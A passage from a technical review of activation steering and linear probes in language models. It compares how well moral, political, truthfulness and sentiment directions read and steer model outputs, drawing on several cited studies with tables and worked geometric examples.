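| Upper bound, all 32 | 0.035 | 0.028 | 0.012 |
| Prompting, all 32 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Identical answers from both vectors | 5% | 8% | 33% |

Every upper bound is less than half of 1/12. Prompting raised one theory's score and lowered the other's in all three models, so the dilemmas and the scoring can distinguish the theories. When both vectors produce the same answer word for word, any rater must give them the same score, so the evidence from identical answers doesn't depend on the scoring model.

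However, the vectors were weak. The strongest push was 20% of the hidden state's length in Llama, 11% in OLMo and 5% in Qwen, and most of Qwen's identical answers also matched its unsteered ones. Two vectors that barely change a model's answers will look interchangeable, so tests with stronger pushes matter more than the main result suggests.

Xu and Sun ran such tests on the first eight dilemmas. With vectors as long as the average difference that the instruction makes, specificity was 0.02 to 0.03 in the three models. At twice that length, it was 0.06 in Llama, 0.14 in OLMo and 0.05 in Qwen. The intervals are wide, so only one of these six results is clearly below the threshold of 1/12. OLMo's 0.14 exceeds the threshold, but both vectors lowered its utilitarian score, and the Kantian one lowered it more. OLMo's text also failed the quality criteria. The results with the longer vectors are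 therefore compatible with some specificity, but at most about a sixth of what prompting achieved.

Xu and Sun built vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone in the same way, and these passed the test, with a specificity of 0.22 to 0.28 at twice the natural length. The method of building vectors is therefore unlikely to be generally at fault.

The scoring is less reliable. Claude Opus 4.6 rescored some of the answers and put every setting in the same category as the first model had, but the two models' Kantian scores correlated at only 0.22 to 0.34. No humans scored the answers.

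### What rival vectors share

Any two vectors can be split into a shared part s and a part d that separates them:

v_K = s + d and v_U = s − d

If two vectors have equal length and cosine similarity c, the part that separates them makes up (1 − c)/2 of each vector's squared length. The Kantian and utilitarian vectors had a similarity of about 0.90 in Llama and Qwen and 0.85 in OLMo, so only 5% to 8% of each vector's squared length distinguishes the theories. The vectors for the two tones had a similarity of 0.2 to 0.5, so 25% to 40% of each one's squared length distinguishes the tones.

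The shared part resembles the effect of an instruction to apply some unnamed ethical framework. Its similarity to the part shared by an economic and a legal perspective is about 0.7, so it may represent a request to take a perspective more than anything about ethics. Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) found a related problem with probes in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*. Probes trained on deontology partly worked on virtue ethics, and the study's probes partly relied on the wording of the benchmark's templates.

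Subtracting one rival's vector from the other removes the part they share. Most of the political directions described so far do this, because they contrast liberal with conservative text. But the subtraction keeps every other difference between the two sets of texts, including the formal, itemised style that Tam found. It also worked poorly here. At its natural length, the separating direction had about a tenth of prompting's selectivity, no more than a random vector had. At higher strengths it reached a quarter to four tenths of prompting's selectivity before the text became too poor.

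Prompting's advantage may come from where the instruction sits. In another test, Xu and Sun replaced the last prompt token's hidden state at every layer with its state under the theory instruction. This had at most 2% of prompting's selectivity. The model apparently attends to the instruction's tokens while it writes, and steering the last prompt token and the answer doesn't supply those tokens.

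Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026), in *Where Paths Split*, report much better control over the same two theories with a different method. It blocks connections between attention heads that serve both theories and the feed-forward units associated with only one of them. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, this moved the utilitarian share from 62% to 84% or 20%, depending on which theory they blocked. But they calculated the share from the probabilities that the model would name either theory after the words "From a":

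utilitarian share = p(utilitarianism) / (p(utilitarianism) + p(deontology))

The two shares always add up to one, so this measure can't show both kinds of reasoning increasing together. A model can also name a theory without applying it. Even on this measure, Vicuna's utilitarian share fell from 81% to 61% when Yuan and colleagues pushed it toward utilitarianism.

### Separate directions for separate political issues

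A direction for left-wing economics may also move a model's views on religion, especially if the direction comes from American text. *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.70 between people's social and economic positions in the United States, but a median correlation of −0.015 across 83 countries.

Hu and colleagues tried to learn a separate direction for each kind of issue. They took 970 headlines from AllSides, a news site that labels political bias, and had GPT-4o write left-leaning and right-leaning comments along four dimensions. From these they learned directions in eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using mean differences, logistic probes and the first principal component of the differences between paired comments. The table gives each method's accuracy at its best layer in the 8-billion-parameter Llama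 3 model.

| Dimension | Left and right poles | Mean difference | Principal component | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | Equality, market | 97.1% | 94.1% | 98.7% |
| Diplomatic | Globe, nation | 98.2% | 83.0% | 99.1% |
| Civil | Liberty, authority | 86.8% | 79.5% | 91.6% |
| Society | Progress, tradition | 87.1% | 80.8% | 96.5% |

The probes averaged 92% to 96% accuracy in all eight models. The principal component was much less reliable, and in the smallest Gemma model it did no better than guessing. Hu and colleagues found that their probes stayed accurate on statements from other sources, while a probe trained on a single left–right axis got worse.

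Their main evidence that the directions are separate is the low similarity between them in late layers. At layer 8 of the Llama model, the principal-component directions for economic equality and civil authority, one from the left and one from the right, had a similarity of 0.85. By layer 28 it had fallen to −0.17. Some of the difference between the late directions may reflect subject matter, because each dimension had its own topics, such as taxes for the economy and guns for civil issues.

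Even perpendicular directions can affect the same answers. *Rule vs. Consequence* describes two such directions, one for the style of moral reasoning and one for the verdict. The style direction had almost no correlation with verdicts (below 0.04), yet steering along it shifted verdicts by more than one standard deviation.

Hu and colleagues did not test whether their interventions affected only the targeted dimension. They show steered answers to a few economic prompts but don't score them on the other three dimensions. When they asked Mistral-7B about inheritance as a legitimate form of wealth, left steering produced an answer that challenged the idea, and right steering produced an enthusiastic endorsement. Stronger right steering led to fragments such as "fully support agree agree".

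Those fragments suggest that the direction may partly represent approval. The training comments could explain this. In three of the four printed examples, the headline concerns a conservative cause or policy, so the right-leaning comment mostly approves and the left-leaning one objects or raises concerns. Another example counts against approval being the whole explanation, because right steering on a statement favouring higher taxes on the rich moved Mistral's likely next words toward "negative" in the middle layers, although the last two layers overrode this.

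A full test would steer along each of the four directions and score every answer on all four dimensions, giving 16 effects. If the directions are specific, the four effects on the intended dimensions should be much larger than the other 12. Prompting would need the same test, because a prompt that specifies some political views may also move others. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026), roles that specified only views on economics and government also moved models' scores on social tradition by 32 to 62 percentage points, compared with 50 to 83 for the economic scores.

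### Five moral foundations

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) measured dose-response curves for more positions and larger models. They used Moral Foundations Theory, which holds that moral judgement draws on distinct concerns for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They tested the base and instruct versions of seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

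For each foundation, they took the average hidden state for about 200 moral scenarios and subtracted the average for about 200 breaches of social convention. They then steered the model by adding or subtracting this difference, scaled to 5%, 10% or 20% of the hidden state's typical length. They measured the model's average rating on the matching part of a moral questionnaire, calculated from the probabilities of the five answer options.

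In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the rating rose almost in a straight line. But Yu and colleagues tried every layer and chose among those where a rising straight line fitted well (R² of at least 0.90), so this result shows only that each of the 68 combinations had at least one such layer. Running random directions through the same search would show how often that happens by chance.

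The slopes also differed greatly. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the slope for authority was 0.041, about a sixth of the 0.239 for care. Yu and colleagues suggest that the signals for authority and loyalty are partly "submerged" into the direction for social norms. This is plausible because obeying a superior is similar to following a convention, and subtracting the average for conventions removes whatever the two share. In support, they found that steering with ten related sparse autoencoder features had a larger effect in 17 of 20 cases. Measuring authority ratings while steering along the social-norm direction would test the idea directly.

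In the main experiment, each vector is scored only on its own foundation. If higher ratings always mean more concern for a foundation, a vector that merely makes the model choose higher numbers would produce all five rising lines. Loyalty and authority would be the best pair for a competing-target test because their representations were only 0.06 to 0.27 standard deviations apart in all 14 models, compared with 0.82 for sanctity and authority in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

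A second experiment partly addresses this. Yu and colleagues steered along the difference between care and authority and gave the models a separate questionnaire on personal values. They subtracted each model's average rating, so a general tendency to give high ratings can't explain the results. The scores moved in the predicted direction in 64 of 84 cases, though some scores are averages of others, so the cases aren't all independent. On a question about the model's own political views, the answers of only 4 of 14 models moved as predicted.

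### What a graded response leaves open

A near-straight dose-response curve is what small pushes along many directions would produce. If the measured score Y changes smoothly with the hidden state, then for a small steering strength α

Y(α) ≈ Y(0) + α(g·v)

where v is the steering vector and g is the direction in which the score rises fastest. Any vector that is not perpendicular to g gives a sloping line. A good linear fit therefore shows that the push was small enough for this approximation, and the slope shows that v affects the score. Neither identifies what v represents.

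Suppose v = p + q, where p represents the intended stance and q represents agreement with whatever the prompt proposes. The slope is then g·p + g·q. A slope of 0.20 could be 0.15 from the stance and 0.05 from agreement, or the other way round. Measuring at more steering strengths doesn't separate the two, because both parts grow together.

The same holds if q represents a tone or a general readiness to moralise. Each of these alternatives predicts an effect that the stance alone does not:

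- If the vector represents agreement, the model will also agree more with the opposite statement.
- A vector for tone will change text on subjects with no political content.
- If it represents moral talk in general, the rival position's score will rise as well.

*Rule vs. Consequence* checks for this. On dilemmas where the rule and the consequences pointed to opposite answers, steering corrected mistakes on questions framed by rules but had no effect on questions framed by consequences. If steering had simply made the model more likely to call any action acceptable, both should have changed. Xu and Sun point out that the study lacks a control vector for the competing framing.

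Agreement is an unlikely explanation for the political essays in Kim and colleagues' study, because the prompt named an issue without proposing a position to agree with. Raters could check the essays for moral or religious language, and score economic and social conservatism separately, without steering a model again.

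## Why the direction that reads best is not the one that steers best

In their political experiments, Kim and colleagues, Zhang, and Tam all steered with the weights of probes, chosen because they predicted well. But accurate prediction is a poor guide to steering. In Llama-2, some late heads predicted lawmakers' scores almost as well as the best heads, yet steering the late layers did not change the essays. Sadeghi and Becker studied this gap by testing a range of directions both as probes and for steering. Their main experiments concern truthfulness and sentiment, not political opinions, but the geometry behind their results could apply to any concept.

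### A two-dimensional example

A probe reads best when it gives little weight to numbers in the hidden state that vary widely within each class. Steering has to change whatever later layers use, which may well include one of those numbers.

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers. Conservative texts average one unit higher than liberal texts on both, so the mean difference is Δμ = (1, 1). Within each class, the numbers vary independently, the first with a variance of 4 and the second with a variance of 0.25. The best linear probe divides each difference by its variance, which gives w = (0.25, 4), so it relies almost entirely on the second number. If the scores follow bell curves, the AUC of a direction w is

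AUC = Φ(w·Δμ / √(2wᵀΣw))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Σ is the within-class covariance matrix, which here contains just the two variances. The AUC is 0.93 for the probe and 0.75 for the mean difference.

Now suppose only the first number affects the opinion the model states. A step of length one along the probe's direction changes that number by 0.06, while the same step along the mean difference changes it by 0.71. The table also includes an intermediate direction and one that changes only the first number.

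| Direction | Unit vector | AUC | Change in the first number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best probe | (0.06, 1.00) | 0.93 | 0.06 |
| Intermediate | (0.36, 0.93) | 0.86 | 0.36 |
| Mean difference | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| First number alone | (1.00, 0.00) | 0.64 | 1.00 |

The probe barely steers the model even though it reads opinion well, and the direction with the strongest steering effect is the worst for reading. These results depend on which of the two numbers the model uses. If it used only the second, the probe would steer better than the mean difference. When nobody knows which number matters, the mean difference is the safer choice because it has 71% of the largest possible effect in either case, while the probe may have almost none.

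In political text, the first number might reflect how strongly a text argues for its side, which varies a lot within a party. The second might reflect a consistent style, like the itemised format that Tam found mostly in Republican tweets. The best probe would then mainly detect style.

A probe can rely on a number that has nothing to do with the concept. Suppose an activation has two numbers, where the first is the stance plus some variation due to topic and the second is that topic variation alone. Subtracting the second from the first leaves only the stance, so (1, −1) is a perfect probe. The mean difference is (1, 0), because the classes don't differ in topic. Steering along the probe would change the second number, which carries only topic, as much as the first.

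### From the probe to the mean difference in small steps

Earlier studies mostly compared two fixed directions, a trained probe and the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker constructed a continuous family that runs from one kind of direction to the other:

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

Here I is the identity matrix, so λ adds the same amount to every variance. In the example, the weights become 1/(4 + λ) and 1/(0.25 + λ). Setting λ = 0 gives the best probe, and setting λ = 2.125, the average of the two variances, gives the intermediate direction in the table. As λ grows further, the two weights become nearly equal and the direction approaches the mean difference.

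In a real model, Sadeghi and Becker also needed λ to make Σ invertible, because they had fewer training texts than there are numbers in a hidden state. The best probe in practice therefore has a λ above zero. They measured λ in multiples of τ, the average within-class variance, and tried 13 values from 0.001τ to 1,000τ, plus the mean difference itself.

The experiments used the instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, along with Qwen3.5 9B, at a layer slightly before the middle of each model. The data were TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions with true and false answers, for truthfulness and 2,000 Yelp reviews for sentiment. The steering effect on truthfulness was the change in the log-likelihood of the true answer relative to the most likely false one. For sentiment, the model received the start of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was", and the effect was the change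 in the odds of eight positive words against eight negative ones.

### Comparing directions at the same disturbance

To keep the comparison fair, Sadeghi and Becker gave every direction the same budget of Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia. For one sentence, the divergence is

KL = Σ p₀(v) log(p₀(v) / p₁(v))

where p₀(v) is the probability that the model gives to v as the next token without steering, p₁(v) is the probability with steering, and the sum runs over all tokens. They set the budget for each model and concept at the divergence that a moderate push along the mean difference produced. The budgets lay between 0.0013 and 0.0028. A divergence of 0.0013 is about what results when a 50–50 choice between two words becomes 52.5–47.5, so these are small disturbances.

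When steering is weak, the divergence grows with the square of the steering strength, while the intended effect grows roughly in proportion to the strength. Suppose direction A shifts an opinion score by 0.30 at a divergence of 0.004, and direction B shifts it by 0.20 at 0.001. Halving A's strength reduces its divergence to 0.001 and its effect to 0.15. B is therefore more efficient, because it has a larger effect at the same divergence.

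### The separation and the unstable optimum

In all three models and for both concepts, the directions near λ = τ read best, with AUCs between 0.96 and 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. The directions that steered best were much closer to the mean difference, with λ between 10τ and 316τ. When Sadeghi and Becker cut the budget to a quarter or raised it fourfold, the best steering direction still had a λ of at least 3τ.

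The table gives steering effects as multiples of the mean difference's effect. Sadeghi and Becker chose each "best" direction on half of the held-out data and measured its effect on the other half. In the original runs, the probe's text differed from the steering prompt. For sentiment, the probe read up to 120 words of a review, but the steering prompt contained only 24. The matched runs used the same template for both.

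| Concept and model | λ = τ, original | λ = τ, matched | Best direction, original | Best direction, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 0.21 | 0.29 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 | 1.07 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 0.76 | 0.22 | 1.31 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.27 | 0.99 |

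For truthfulness in Llama and Qwen, the direction at λ = τ had at most 29% of the mean difference's effect. For sentiment, an intermediate direction appeared to steer 27% to 56% better than the mean difference in the original runs. With matched texts, that advantage disappeared in two models and shrank in the third. In Gemma, matching the texts for truthfulness weakened the mean difference so much that even the direction near the best probe did better.

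The mean difference is therefore not always the best direction for steering. The more reliable finding is that the best steering direction lies closer to the mean difference than the best probe does. This held in all six matched comparisons and in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exception was an early layer of Llama, where steering along the mean difference slightly reduced truthfulness. In four of the 59, the sets of near-best directions for reading and steering overlapped. The 60 combinations come from only three models and two datasets, so they amount to far fewer than 60 independent tests.

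The best value of λ also depends on the layer and on how researchers apply the direction. When Sadeghi and Becker rotated the hidden state toward a direction instead of adding it, an intermediate direction steered truthfulness 73% better than the mean difference in Llama and 40% better in Qwen. The intermediate directions had an advantage because rotating toward them affected task text more strongly than neutral text. A researcher who wants the best steering direction for an opinion has to search for λ rather than copy a value from this study.

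A simple approximation explains most of the pattern. If only the part of a push that lies along Δμ affects the model's behaviour, the effect of a direction relative to the mean difference is

relative effect ≈ (a / a_Δμ) × cos(w, Δμ)

where a and a_Δμ are the strengths at which the direction and the mean difference reach the same budget. At the probe end of the family, the cosine was only 0.25 to 0.46, and the budget allowed a push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong. The predicted curves correlated with the measured ones at 0.91 or more. The prediction was too low for some intermediate directions on sentiment, so other parts of the push must also matter there.

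In the layer sweep, the effect of steering at late layers varied greatly between concepts. At layer 28 of Llama, a probe could still detect truthfulness with an AUC of 0.937, but steering with the mean difference had almost no effect (0.011, compared with 0.455 at layer 10). Steering for sentiment was strongest at layer 28. The sentiment test depends only on the next word, which steering at a late layer can presumably change directly. Writing a political essay takes more than changing one word, which may be why Llama-2's late heads had no effect on it.

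### Carrying directions from one model to another

Sadeghi and Becker also tested whether probes and steering directions from one model work in another. They fitted linear maps between the models' hidden states on 12,800 neutral texts. A steering vector is a change in the hidden state, so they passed it through the map from model A to model B. A probe scores hidden states, so they used the map in the other direction, in effect translating B's hidden state into A's space and scoring it there.

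The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUC of the receiving model's own probe. The transferred mean difference kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect. In 11 of 12 cases, this was a smaller share than the probe kept of its AUC. Nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive by the thresholds that Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance. The maps also fitted the truthfulness and sentiment texts less well than neutral text, which may explain part of the lost steering effect.

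If a partisan probe trained on Llama also worked on Qwen, this would show that the two models encode party in similar ways that a probe can read. It would be much weaker evidence that the same political vector steers both models.

### Which parts of a truth probe affect the answer

A direction can also contain parts that affect the output and parts that only help a probe read the direction. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested this with a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They gave the model factual statements, told it to answer deceptively, and recorded whether it answered "True" or "False". The probe separated true from false statements with an AUC of 0.98.

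They then split the probe's score into contributions from the 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder, as Tam did with the partisan score, and ranked the features by probe alignment and by gradient sensitivity. Probe alignment is |w·dᵢ|, where w is the probe's direction and dᵢ is the direction of feature i. Gradient sensitivity measures how much a small change in a feature's activity would change the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 12 features ranked in the top 100 on both. The table shows how often the answer flipped when they removed different parts of the hidden state.

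| Removed from the hidden state | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| The whole truth direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features that are both probe-aligned and gradient-sensitive | 12.1% |
| The 16 most probe-aligned features | 6.8% |
| 16 random features | 0.7% |

Removing the 16 most probe-aligned features had a smaller effect than removing the features on both lists, even though it changed the hidden state more (by 13.9% of its length, compared with 5.7%). The most gradient-sensitive features also had little effect on their own, flipping about 5% of answers.

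Tiwari and colleagues also selected 16 features by how much they contributed to the probe's score, counting both their alignment with the probe and how active they were. Removing these features flipped 17.6% of answers, nearly as many as removing the whole direction. A probe can therefore help find the features that affect answers, but its weights alone are not enough, because a feature that is strongly aligned with the probe but rarely active contributes little to the score or the answer.

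Two details weaken the result. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed. Features on both lists flipped 12.2% of answers, and features that only the probe ranked highly flipped 8.5%. Also, of 800 answers, 86 changed from "True" to "False" and only four from "False" to "True". The features may therefore support the answer "True" in general, much as a vector for agreement can be mistaken for a political one.

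### Directions that steer but read poorly

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of reading and steering. It tested 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, at each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. It measured reading by AUC. For steering, GPT-4o-mini gave each response three scores from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any one makes the overall score zero.

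| Method | Reading (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen by its AUC | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Direction trained for both purposes | 0.938 | 0.543 |

The probe and the mean difference read equally well, but the mean difference steered more than twice as well. The features chosen by label read much worse than the probe but steered better. Choosing features by AUC made them read far better without improving the steering. The direction that Wu and colleagues trained for both reading and steering did well at both, so the two don't have to conflict. Prompting still steered best, with a score of 0.894.

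Wu and colleagues read with the autoencoder's encoder, which measures how active each feature is, and steered with its decoder, which holds the direction that each feature adds to the hidden state. Their autoencoder results therefore don't quite compare two uses of the same direction. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) point out in *Steering LLMs?* that an encoder, like a probe, may reflect more than the signal of interest, so they treat the decoder direction as the better representation of a feature.

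Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, explain why many features that read well fail to steer. They distinguish input features, which respond to particular words in the text, from output features, which make the model produce particular words. For each feature, they find the 20 tokens that its direction favours most when they convert it straight into token scores. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that are among these 20. For the output score, they amplify the feature after the words "In my experience," and calculate

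output score = P(amplified) − P(original), with P = (1 − r/V)p

where p is the probability of the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens, r is its rank and V is the size of the vocabulary.

One feature in layer 8 of a Gemma model responded to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score near zero. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school". A feature for "hair" in layer 22 had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it at a suitable strength made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl's hair. Few features scored high on both measures. Features with high input scores were mostly in early layers, and those with high output scores were mostly in late ones.

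Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the AxBench steering score in Gemma-2-9B from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 (about 86%) and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31 (about 21%). Arad and colleagues describe the improvement as two- to threefold, but that compares the filtered features with the lower scores Wu and colleagues reported, rather than with their own unfiltered features.

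Later work also supports choosing features by their effects, though not by effects alone. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing features only by their correlation with a behaviour gives suboptimal steering. It also reports that features close to a probe's direction tend to steer about as well as the selected ones, so similarity to a probe has some use. Jørgensen and Hansen combined labelled texts with the output score and got close to the benchmark's results for LoRA, a light retraining method.

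The output score rewards features that produce a small set of words, which is a weakness for political opinions because a stance is more than vocabulary. A feature that makes the model write "taxpayers" or "marginalised" could score well and make an essay sound partisan without changing its position on the issue.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested whether steering can make a model do a task even when the answer cannot be read from its unsteered hidden states. The tests covered 12 simple tasks, such as giving a word's antonym, in six models. Nadaf first read the hidden states with the model's own output step instead of a trained probe. In 10 of the 72 task-model combinations, a mean-difference vector made the model do the task although this method could not read the correct answer at any layer. In three, the answer was readable but steering failed. A small nonlinear probe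 then found the answer in five of the ten cases, and no method found it in the other five. Nadaf tested whether the answer was readable, which is a different question from whether the steering vector separated two classes.

### What each result implies for an opinion probe

No published study seems to have repeated Sadeghi and Becker's comparison on political opinions. The closest evidence is Tam's finding that the probe read partisanship better (0.945) than the mean difference did (0.715), a gap similar to those for truthfulness and sentiment. The two directions can also be nearly the same. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.98 to 0.99 between them for compassion, but only 0.80 for honesty in a Qwen model, where the two classes overlapped more. Tam's large gap suggests that the choice of direction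 could matter a great deal for partisanship.

Researchers could test this without new data. For two-way labels such as party, ridge regression produces directions from the same family, with its penalty acting as λ. They could fit the partisan probe with increasingly heavy penalties, steer with each version at a strength that produces the same divergence on neutral text, and see which penalty gives the largest political effect.

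A direction that isn't the best for steering can still work. In *Don't Ask* (2026), a study of models' numerical self-reports, steering along a probe shifted responses the intended way in all 32 combinations of model and concept. A judge picked the response steered toward the intended side in 63% to 97% of comparisons. By contrast, Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, could predict from a small model's early reasoning whether it would answer correctly, but steering did not consistently improve its accuracy with any of seven ways of choosing a direction, including the probe's weights and the mean difference. The tests were small, but the result is plausible because a probe may detect that reasoning is going well even if steering along a single direction can't improve it.

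The table shows what a researcher can infer from each combination of results. "Steers" means the direction shifts the opinion more than random directions do at the same level of disturbance.

| Result for an opinion direction | What it supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Reads well and steers | The direction can affect stated opinions | Whether the model relies on it without steering, and whether it represents stance or something related |
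| Reads well and does not steer, but the mean difference does | The probe is a poor direction for steering | Which parts of the mean difference cause the effect |
| Reads well, and neither it nor the mean difference steers at any layer | The readable signal may be a by-product | Whether the model uses the signal in a way that adding a vector can't imitate |
| Reads poorly and steers | The direction affects the output | Whether it changes the stance or only vocabulary or agreement |
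| Neither reads nor steers | Very little | Whether the layer, the labels or the assumption of a single direction is wrong |

When a probe reads well but does not steer, the next thing to try is therefore the mean difference, along with some directions between it and the probe. The probe's failure to steer does not by itself show that the model does not use political information. In the two-dimensional example, the model uses a number to which the probe gives almost no weight.

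A steering test can also fail because of the questions chosen. When Sadeghi and Becker steered the three models toward answering "I don't know", the share of such answers rose by 18 to 44 percentage points on questions where the model's wrong answers varied from sample to sample, but by only 2 to 5 points where it kept giving the same wrong answer. A political direction might appear to fail on an issue where the model always gives the same answer and succeed on one where its answers already vary. Sampling answers to each question several times without steering would show on which issues the model's answers are easy to change.

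A direction that steers but reads poorly is useful for changing what a model writes but not for measuring its stance. In the two-dimensional example, the first number alone has the largest effect on the opinion, but its AUC is only 0.64, so it would often rank a liberal text as more conservative than a conservative one. Researchers can use one direction to measure an opinion and another to change it, as long as they don't treat the measuring direction's accuracy as evidence about the steering direction's effects.
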